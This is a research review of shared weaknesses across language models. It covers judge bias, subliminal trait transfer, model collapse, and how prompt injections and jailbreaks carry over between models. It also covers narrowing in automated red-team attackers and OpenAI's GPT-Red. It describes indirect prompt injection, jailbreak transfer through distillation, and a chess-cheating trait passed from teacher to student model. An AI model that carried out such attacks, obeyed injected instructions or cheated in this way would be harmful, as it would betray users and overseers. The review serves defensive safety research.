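They also tried wording the request differently, for example by asking for an unexpected image. The most common idea then made up 34–35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The models could therefore give less common answers but rarely did so by default, so the problem is a lack of variety rather than a blind spot. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared or synthetic training data may have made the answers alike, but say the exact causes are unclear.

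### Judges that favour their students

A model that judges another model with the same weaknesses will mark some wrong answers as right. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and found that every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Goel and colleagues found a similar bias across companies. Their nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

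These comparisons don't show where the similarity came from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training directly. They trained each copy of one base model on a different teacher's answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The teachers then judged the students against each other. Because the students differed only in whose answers they had learned from, any favouritism towards a judge's own student must come from training on that judge's outputs.

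The researchers measured the favouritism by comparing each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both judges. If both students win 60% of comparisons under their own teacher and 40% under the other judge, each averages 50%, so the favouritism score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%.

When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were the teachers, the score was 23.6% for one base model and 27.9% for another. It was somewhat lower when the teachers were Llama 3.3 and Gemini, and close to zero when they were GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues then varied how the judges were related to the models that wrote the training answers.

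| Who wrote the student's training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| A closely related model from the judge's company | 8.9% |
| A more distantly related model from the judge's company | 2.8% |

The second row shows that the bias was almost as strong after a second round of training. The amount of synthetic data also affected it, and even small shares produced some bias.

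Li and colleagues also trained students on a model's choices between pairs of answers instead of on its own answers, and the score fell to 5.2%. In this experiment, learning a model's preferences had a weaker effect than imitating its writing.

Much of the favouritism concerned style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Favouritism was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems. Students therefore take on features that their teachers like, but these experiments don't show that students and teachers fail on the same questions.

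### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers also tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

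Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when the teacher and student had the same base model, but not when a GPT model taught a Qwen model. They attribute this to models with the same base starting from the same internal numbers, or weights. Any training that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which can change its behaviour on other subjects.

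Traits that are more useful or more worrying can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used teachers and students with the same base model and kept anything related to the trait out of the training data.

| Trait | Student before training | Student after training | Control students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 26.6% |
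| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | At most 7.3% |

The control students trained on material from models without the trait. For the letter-counting task, the controls used a slightly different training setup, in which the trained teacher's student reached 44.1%. A student also partly learned a hidden rule, answering in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

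A shared base model makes the effect much stronger, but it may not be essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences from teacher models with a favourite animal. They varied what teacher and student had in common and counted how often a student preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

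| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

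The preference passed between unrelated models more often than expected by chance, but usually weakly. The strongest of these transfers often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families.

Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities. But those probabilities can reveal the teacher's favourite animal directly, because the teacher gives animal names a higher probability even when the text is about something else. In one pair of different-sized models, removing animal names from the comparison eliminated almost all of the transfer.

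The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they used LoRA, a common method that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model, but not when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with a different opening instruction from the one used in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so the effect does not require LoRA.

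All these experiments isolate the effect of the teacher's outputs, because the control students trained in the same way on material from another source. But the researchers gave the teachers their traits on purpose, so the results show that training on outputs can pass on a fault, not how often ordinary blind spots spread this way. The risk is greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to train another with the same base.

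### Losing rare cases over generations

Rare material may disappear when each generation of models is trained on the output of the last. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this kind of decline in 2023 and published their findings in *Nature* in 2024. As *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) summarises the claim, repeated training on synthetic data alone eventually ruins a model.

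Suppose a type of case appears once on average in a training set, and each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training data. There is a 37% chance that the first model's training set doesn't include the case. If each later model trains only on a new set of the same size generated by the previous model, the chance that the case is missing rises to 53% for the second model and 84% for the tenth. Once the case is missing from one set, it cannot return, because later models have no other source for it.

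This depends on throwing away the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not happen if each generation's synthetic data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. In the example, a case in the original data would then remain available to every later model. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that the model's error can stay within limits even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

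*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share becomes negligible. The disagreement is partly about definitions, so both conclusions can be true. The paper counts a model as harmed if it does worse than one trained on the same amount of purely real data, whereas the more optimistic results are about whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next.

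Neither test directly measures blind spots. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists the loss of rare cases as a separate definition of collapse, in which a model handles common cases but fails on unusual ones. A model's average error may hardly change when this happens. Collapse within one line of models also doesn't mean that separate lines lose the same cases, though they would be more likely to if they all trained on the same synthetic text.

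### Do attacks carry over between families?

An attack that works on several models is a direct sign of a shared weakness. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while working. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

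The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on the most robust model worked about as well on other model families as they did when repeated on the same model. Attacks that worked on a weak model mostly failed against strong ones. This pattern depends more on the attack's strength than on how closely the models are related, since an attack that beats the most robust model is likely to beat weaker ones.

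Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from the same developer, may also share weaknesses. Apart from attacks on Opus itself, only those that had beaten Sonnet succeeded against Opus more than 10% of the time. But Sonnet was one of the most robust models, so the strength of those attacks may also explain this.

The sample also included only 44 attacks that had beaten Opus. Participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which makes weaknesses look more widely shared. The organisers held further rounds in 2026, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the rates above may not hold for newer models. The competition shows that models share weaknesses, but not whether they got them from each other.

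Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, come closer to testing that. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. They ran 10,329 jailbreaks on 20 models from three families and measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text internally. A jailbreak that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented text similarly.

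They then made models more similar by distillation, training a student model on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this for three pairs from different families. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests, and they also trained the student on its own refusals to preserve its safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three, attacks that worked on the student became more successful against the teacher.

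This is the best evidence that training on outputs can make two models vulnerable to the same attacks, because the experiment compared each student before and after distillation. It would be stronger with a control student trained on a third model's answers, since any extra training might change which attacks work. The experiment also measured the transfer of attacks from student to teacher. To test whether a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses, researchers could collect attacks that beat the teacher and check whether more of them beat the student after distillation than before.

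## Do automated attackers of language models also narrow during training?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its developer or an evaluator to find its failures before others do. People do much of this by hand, but developers also train language models to do it. The attacker and its target can then learn by playing against each other, as agents in Go or StarCraft do. If the attacker settles on a few strategies, the target gets no practice against the others, and tests with that attacker won't cover them.

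OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes narrowing as a familiar problem. Automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Experiments published in 2026 measured how the variety of attacks changes during training, and their results seem to conflict on whether a defender that keeps learning can preserve that variety.

### The attacker-defender loop

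Training repeats four steps:

1. The attacker receives a request that the defender ought to refuse, and writes prompts meant to make the defender comply.
2. The defender answers each prompt.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each attack succeeded.
4. An update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones.

In attacker-only training, the defender stays frozen, as KataGo did when Wang and colleagues attacked it. In co-training, the defender also learns to resist the attacks. Its training usually includes harmless requests, because it could otherwise become safe by refusing everything.

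The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, the share of its attacks that work. This rate doesn't measure variety, so an attacker that always sends the same working prompt would score 100%.

### How the reward favours repetition

Several of the experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and the method compares each attack with the rest of its group:

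weight = (attack's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation.

Training makes attacks with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks, each scored 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If two succeed, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Each success then has a weight of 0.875 ÷ 0.331 = +2.65, and each failure −0.125 ÷ 0.331 = −0.38.

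| Successes out of 16 | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If two of the 16 attacks succeed, the update pushes the attacker strongly towards those two and slightly away from the other 14. The next group will therefore tend to resemble the two that succeeded. The other 14 become less likely, even though some may have used a good approach badly. Once all 16 attacks succeed, each has zero weight in the update, so the reward doesn't push the attacker to try a new approach even if all 16 used the same one.

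A small advantage for one approach can make an attacker nearly abandon another that also works. Suppose an attacker divides its attacks evenly between approach A, which succeeds 20% of the time, and approach B, which succeeds 10% of the time. As a simplification, let each approach's share of the next round equal its share of this round's successes. Over four rounds, A's share rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. The attacker's overall success rate rises from 15% to about 19%, while B's share falls to 6%. If B exposes a different weakness in the defender, the attacker has nearly stopped testing for it.

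### How much variety do attackers lose?

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train both attackers and defenders. They first trained an attacker alone, then alternated between attacker and defender every ten steps, for up to 500 steps. They report that the attackers tended to collapse onto a narrow set of framings.

The measurements of variety come from attackers trained alone for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. When an attacker wrote eight attacks on the same request, it nearly always used the same kind of framing and changed only the wording. The comparison did not include the attacker before training, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed.

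The narrowing may also have affected the defenders. After co-training with the larger of two attackers, a defender's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks in a different style. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that practice against a narrow range of attacks may explain the difference, but they did not test this by training a defender against more varied attacks. They also did not use versions of the defender from after the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender too closely to the attacker's few strategies.

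Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity from the start of training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was the smaller Phi-4-mini. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 requests and then received one GRPO update. The defender received an update after every second iteration. The attacker's reward depended only on whether a single judge marked the attack as successful.

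After each update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. The distance between two attacks is small if they are similar in meaning. Tava's measure of variety, attack diversity retention, compares the trained attacker with the untrained one:

retention = (sum over requests of the average distance between attacks after training) ÷ (the same sum before training).

A retention of 1 means that attacks on the same request are as varied as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. In one run, the average distance between attacks fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so retention was 0.60.

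Tava trained three attackers from different random seeds for 24 iterations. In final checks with newly written attacks, they kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their original variety. The share of requests on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level, then fell.

An automatic classifier sorted the successful attacks into seven broad strategy families. Across the three runs, one family grew from 14% of successes in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three. In the final iteration, its share was 79% in one run, 63% in another and only 32% in the third. The third attacker still used several families but lost as much variety as the others by Tava's main measure, so its attacks must have become more alike within families.

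The three runs shared no attacks, but all moved towards the same family. The training recipe itself may favour that family, or it may have been the easiest one to succeed with because the runs used the same starting attacker model, defender or judge.

### Six possible causes

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) compared three further runs to look for the cause. One repeated the co-training, one kept the defender frozen, and one used co-training with half the attacker's learning rate, so the attacker changed more slowly. Tava planned to run each for 12 iterations but extended them to 24 after seeing the results.

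| Run | Retention, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Attack success, iteration 12 | Attack success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-training, half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The success rates are against the untrained defender in all three runs, so they are comparable.

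At iteration 12, the co-trained attacker seemed to have kept most of its variety, while the attacker facing a frozen defender had lost half. By iteration 24, the two hardly differed. The attacker with half the learning rate kept more variety but made less progress. When Tava compared the attackers at similar success rates instead of at the same iteration, this attacker no longer had the most variety.

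Tava considered six possible causes of the narrowing.

| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | What Tava found |
|---|---|---|
| The defender adapts | The defender learns to refuse most attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Attacks also narrowed with a frozen defender |
| Some attacks work better from the start | Training concentrates on them | Attacks similar to earlier successes worked 10–15 percentage points more often |
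| The reward repeats successes | Each update makes successful attacks more common | Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general |
| Only some attacks enter each update | The selected attacks may be unrepresentative | The selected attacks were about as varied as the rest |
| A few updates are very large | The attacker jumps into a narrow range and returns slowly | Attacks also narrowed when all updates were small |
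| The measure is misleading | Longer attacks look more alike | Adjusting for length removed part of the decline |

Tava concludes that the narrowing probably begins between the judge's score and the attacker's next attacks, from the second and third causes combined. Some attacks work better than others, and rewarding only success makes the better ones more common.

To test for the second cause, Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. If the earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was more likely to succeed too. This held even with a frozen defender, and also just after defender updates, which should have made earlier successes less predictive.

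Part of the evidence for the third cause is that in all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, successful attacks on a request were closer together than all attacks on that request. The smaller number of successes doesn't explain this, because a random selection of attacks would have the same average distance as the full set. But Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, how over-represented a family was among successes hardly predicted whether its share would grow in the next iteration, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. If the reward drives the narrowing, it may act mostly within families, where this comparison would not detect it.

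The clearest sign of narrowing was how the attacks began. In the last four iterations, the most common four-word opening appeared in 83–88% of the co-trained attacker's attacks and 80–92% of those written against the frozen defender. Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded about 60% of the time in both runs. Attacks with other openings still succeeded about half the time, so the attacker had largely stopped using other openings that often worked. An opening is only a rough sign of strategy, though, and the rest of the wording remained varied.

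Adjusting for length matters most when judging how much variety the attackers lost. The average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and longer attacks were already more similar to one another before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention at iteration 24 was 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with half the learning rate. These estimates are rough because most of the later attacks fell into the longest group.

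### Did co-training delay the narrowing?

Tava estimates that updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six iterations. Retention first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with co-training. But each arrangement was run only once, and retention already differed by 0.16 between the two runs just before the first defender update, when their settings were still identical.

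The earlier co-training runs make a six-iteration delay less convincing. Their retention first fell below 0.75 at iterations 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than with the frozen defender. At iteration 12, their retention was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so the new co-training run's 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen-defender run was still well below all four, so co-training may well have slowed the narrowing somewhat. Estimating by how much would require several more runs with a frozen defender.

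The defender was also a weak opponent. Each of its updates used at most 96 training pairs and took about 12 steps. By the end of co-training, 57% to 65% of the attacks still worked against the current defender, even though it had trained on many similar ones. When most attacks succeed, training does little to change the attacker's approach. A lightly trained defender did not prevent narrowing in this experiment, but a stronger one might have.

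The judge may also have caused the narrowing. Tava used a single judge and did not have people check its decisions. If the judge too easily counted certain attacks as successful, the attacker would have learned to write those, whether or not they exposed a real failure. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge would help show whether this happened.

### Co-training that kept more variety

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* with Self-RedTeam, a method they first released in 2025. A single language model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. In each game, the attacker rewrites a seed prompt, and the defender answers the new version. Some seeds are harmful requests, and others are harmless requests that resemble them. The attacker wins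 if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

Both roles generate reasoning before their output, and neither has access to the other's reasoning. Besides the result of the game, the reward depends on following the required format and, for the attacker, on keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. None of these terms directly rewards variety.

After 200 training steps, Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those from an attacker-only model, which was trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker-only model used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. After adjusting for uneven use of the tactics, they put the effective number of tactics at 1.9 for the attacker-only model and 4.6 for Self-RedTeam.

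But a changing defender can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of Self-RedTeam without the hidden reasoning, and its attacks were the least varied of all, even though its defender was learning too. So the reasoning step was at least as important as the changing defender. It may help by letting the attacker plan a different attack for each seed before writing.

Self-RedTeam's attacker also faced a stronger opponent than Tava's did. The defender started poorly but improved steadily, and the attacker's success rate fell during training. An approach that stops working no longer earns a reward, so the attacker has to find another.

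Self-RedTeam's defenders also did better than defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks. On a set of harmful requests disguised using jailbreaks, the original Qwen2.5-14B model failed 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and Self-RedTeam reduced it to 37.2%. This supports training against an attacker that keeps learning, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from varied attacks and how much from stronger ones.

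Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, at least according to the judge. If even one prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could win every game by sending it, and the defender would do better to refuse everything, so the two would not be at equilibrium. However, the proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. An attacker that has narrowed may never try the prompt that would still work, so training can level off while the defender is still vulnerable to it.

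### One defender or many

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, both those hidden in material a model reads and those sent to it directly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run about as large as the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses for its recent GPT-5 models.

In each training game, GPT-Red receives a task, a goal and a defender. It can try draft attacks on the defender and revise them after seeing the responses, before submitting a final attack. A check then rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not control. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the original task. OpenAI later used GPT-Red in training and testing GPT-5.6.

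In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, training an attacker against a single defender often led to a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including ones that resisted different kinds of attack. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at attacking the defender it had trained against, but did worse against others and was more likely to collapse. They give no figures for how much variety the attackers lost in either case.

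In an early run, GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defender models. Wallace and colleagues then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, and the researchers conclude that GPT-Red had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

This is reasonable, since GPT-Red could test a defender before choosing its attack. But attacks may also fail to carry over because some defenders are stronger, as in the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. A better test would look for pairs of defenders where each resists the attacks that beat the other, because a difference in strength can't explain why attacks fail in both directions.

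Even attacks fitted to each defender don't show much variety against any one of them. An attacker could learn nine approaches, one for each defender, and always use the same one against a given defender. It would have much more variety overall than an attacker with a single approach, but each defender would still train against only one unless the developer also trained it on the attacks found for the others.

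OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), explains that improving defenders force GPT-Red to find stronger and more varied attacks. The attacker did change its strategies during training. Its success rate fell when a defender learned to resist an approach and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating almost all versions of the defender, so the attacker had not simply forgotten its old skills. But an attacker that changes its approach over time may still use only one at a time, and its successive attacks can all be variations on one idea, as they were in Go.

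### Why the results differ

Across the studies, attackers trained against a single fixed defender tend to narrow. How much co-training helps varies between studies, but they also differ in several other ways that could affect this result.

| Study | Length of attacker training | Defenders | Attacker's reward | How the study assessed variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tava | 24 updates | One, frozen or lightly trained | Success only | Distance between attacks on the same request |
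| Bullwinkel and colleagues (measurements of variety) | 200 steps | One, frozen | Success and quality of the prompt | Distance between attacks on the same request, wording and inspection by hand |
| Liu and colleagues | 200 steps | One, frozen or learning | Success, format and keeping to the type of seed | Distance between attacks on different seeds, and tactics |
| Wallace and colleagues | Not comparable in steps | One or many | Success of valid attacks | Whether attacks carry over to other defenders |

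Training length alone could explain why Tava's results differ from those of Liu and colleagues. If Tava had stopped at iteration 12, as planned, the main finding would have been that co-training preserved much more variety than training against a frozen defender. That advantage disappeared only in the second half of the run. Self-RedTeam might also have narrowed with more training, but comparing the number of steps can't show whether it would have, because a step changes the model by different amounts in the two experiments. Continuing Self-RedTeam's training until its variety levelled off would be more informative.

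The measures of variety also capture different things. If an attacker uses the same approach for 100 seeds on 100 different topics, its attacks will look varied across seeds, but eight attacks on any one seed will be nearly the same. Tava's measure would detect this repetition, but the distance measure that Liu and colleagues used might not. Their attacker-only model kept returning to a few topics whatever the seed, so some of Self-RedTeam's higher score may come from keeping closer to its seeds. However, Self-RedTeam also scored much higher when attacks were sorted by tactic, a comparison in which topic matters less.

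Differences in reward are harder to assess. Self-RedTeam's attacker has to get harmful answers to some prompts and refusals to others, and a single approach is unlikely to do both well. Tava's attacker only had to get harmful answers. But adding terms to the reward doesn't necessarily prevent narrowing. Bullwinkel and colleagues also rewarded attackers for fluent prompts that kept to the request, and those attackers still narrowed. An attacker can meet such requirements with the same approach every time.

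The number of defenders is probably the most useful difference, because it affects which approaches are rewarded. With one defender, the attacker can succeed by repeating whatever works best against it. If several defenders resist different attacks, no single approach may work on all of them, so the attacker gets more reward by keeping several. Defenders that share a weakness wouldn't have this effect, because the same attack would work on all of them. The successful run with nine frozen defenders also suggests that defenders don't have to keep learning for an attacker to develop different approaches, as long as they differ from each other.

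An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the number of defenders and whether they learn, while keeping the attacker, reward and judge the same. It would need several runs of each kind and enough training for the variety of attacks to level off. Researchers should also measure variety both within and across requests, since an attacker can score well on one and badly on the other.

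### Rewarding variety directly

Developers can also try to keep the attacker's choices unpredictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two methods that prevent a model from assigning too much probability to a few next words. One method, a bonus for unpredictability, raised the average distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 but reduced the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. With a larger bonus, the attacker started to write nonsense.

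The second method adjusted the updates to keep the unpredictability steady, but left both the distance and the success rate almost unchanged. Manual inspection showed that neither method restored much variety of strategy. The bonus produced a wider range of settings and characters, but the approach was still much the same. One strategy can be worded in many ways, so a model's word choice can be unpredictable even when it keeps using the same strategy.

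A reward can instead compare whole attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a term for variety to the attacker's training. The successful attacks became less alike, and the attacker did better outside the conditions it had trained for, though slightly worse within them. But with some settings, including those that had worked best without the term, training failed and the attacks almost never succeeded, which the researchers could not explain.

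A reward for distance has the same limitation as the behavioural bonuses used in games, because an attack can be unusual without exposing a new weakness. A more direct approach would give extra reward to attacks that work where the attacker's existing approaches fail. Training against many defenders already does some of this, but only for weaknesses that the defenders don't all share.

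## What does a red team miss when it shares a history with the model it tests?

Suppose a language model has 1,000 weaknesses, and three testers each find 700 of them. If the testers work independently, the chance that all three miss a particular weakness is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%, so together they miss 27.

Now suppose that none of the three testers can see 200 of the weaknesses, perhaps because they learned from the same examples, but each still finds 700. Each then finds 87.5% of the other 800. Together they miss one or two of those 800 and all of the 200, which is about 20% of the total and more than seven times as many as before.

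Testers can't find out whether they share a blind spot by comparing their lists of weaknesses. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can estimate the number of weaknesses in the same way. If two testers each find 700 and have 490 in common, the estimated total is 700 × 700 ÷ 490 = 1,000. A shared blind spot makes the lists overlap more, which lowers the estimate.

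| | Independent testers | Testers with a shared blind spot | Independent testers, fewer weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Found by each tester | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Found by both testers in any pair | 490 | 613 | 613 |
| Total estimated from the overlap | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Found by at least one tester | 973 | 798 | 798 |
| Missed by all three | 27 | 202 | 2 |

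The last two columns differ only in the first and last rows, which the testers can't see. Strong agreement among them could therefore mean that they have found nearly everything, or that they are all missing the same fifth. Adding testers with the same blind spot doesn't help, because even a hundred of them would miss the 200 invisible weaknesses.

Even a fairly weak outside tester can reveal the difference. Suppose a fourth tester without the blind spot finds 30% of weaknesses of every kind. In the middle column this tester finds 300 weaknesses, about 60 of them new. In the last column the tester finds 240, of which probably at most one is new. The share of new finds in the middle column, 60 out of 300, is also a good estimate of the share of all weaknesses that the first three testers missed.

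Developers can also plant known flaws in a copy of the model through training and ask the testers to find them. If all three testers miss the same 20 of 100 planted flaws, when about three would be expected if they missed flaws independently, they probably share a blind spot. But developers can only plant the kinds of flaw they think of, so a developer with the same blind spot as the testers would not plant the flaws that expose it.

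### An attacker with the same ancestors

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, shares much of its history with GPT-5.6, the model family that OpenAI released in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against OpenAI's models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, because OpenAI had used such attackers in training since GPT-5.2.

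This history could hide weaknesses in two ways. An attacker built from GPT-5.5 may rarely produce kinds of attack that GPT-5.5 was unlikely to write. GPT-5.6 also practised against GPT-Red's attacks, so its results against GPT-Red partly reflect how well it has learned to handle one opponent. In Go, a program that had trained against a long series of attackers still lost most games, at moderate search, to an attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately.

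A shared history may also help an attacker. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text similarly, so practicing against GPT-5.5 may prepare an attacker well for related models. GPT-Red could therefore be unusually good at finding some of GPT-5.6's weaknesses and unusually bad at finding others. Researchers would have to compare it with an equally well-trained attacker from another model family to find out, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

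OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 by having GPT-Red attack it in scenarios modelled on the 2025 prompt injection competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in material the model reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship model, 3.32% against the smaller Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the fastest and cheapest. When GPT-Red sent its attacks directly in chat, only about 0.05% worked against Sol.

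These are averages over single attempts, but a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the easier scenarios. GPT-Red beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, but that result can't be compared with the 3.77% because it counts scenarios instead of attempts.

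### Which checks were independent?

GPT-Red's attacks were only part of the testing. The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues and from two OpenAI documents, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the latter of which describes the company's next major model. A fully independent check would need attackers from outside OpenAI who could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

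| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Adapted to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks and tasks | GPT-Red | No | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Yes | 2.94–3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | No | None succeeded |
| Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | Public contests | No | 27.0% chance of a success in 15 attempts (Sol) |
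| Jailbreak tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Outside experts | Yes | Succeeded in every round |

For the first test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the half of GPT-Red's attacks that had succeeded least often, and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded one dataset for each kind of task from training, along with all agentic coding. GPT-5.6's resistance extended to the harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, so any kind it never produces was missing from these tests as well as from training.

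The human-written attacks don't have this problem, and after OpenAI corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. However, participants wrote these attacks for older models, most of which ran with their reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at a high reasoning setting. Nobody revised the attacks for GPT-5.6. This matters because in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

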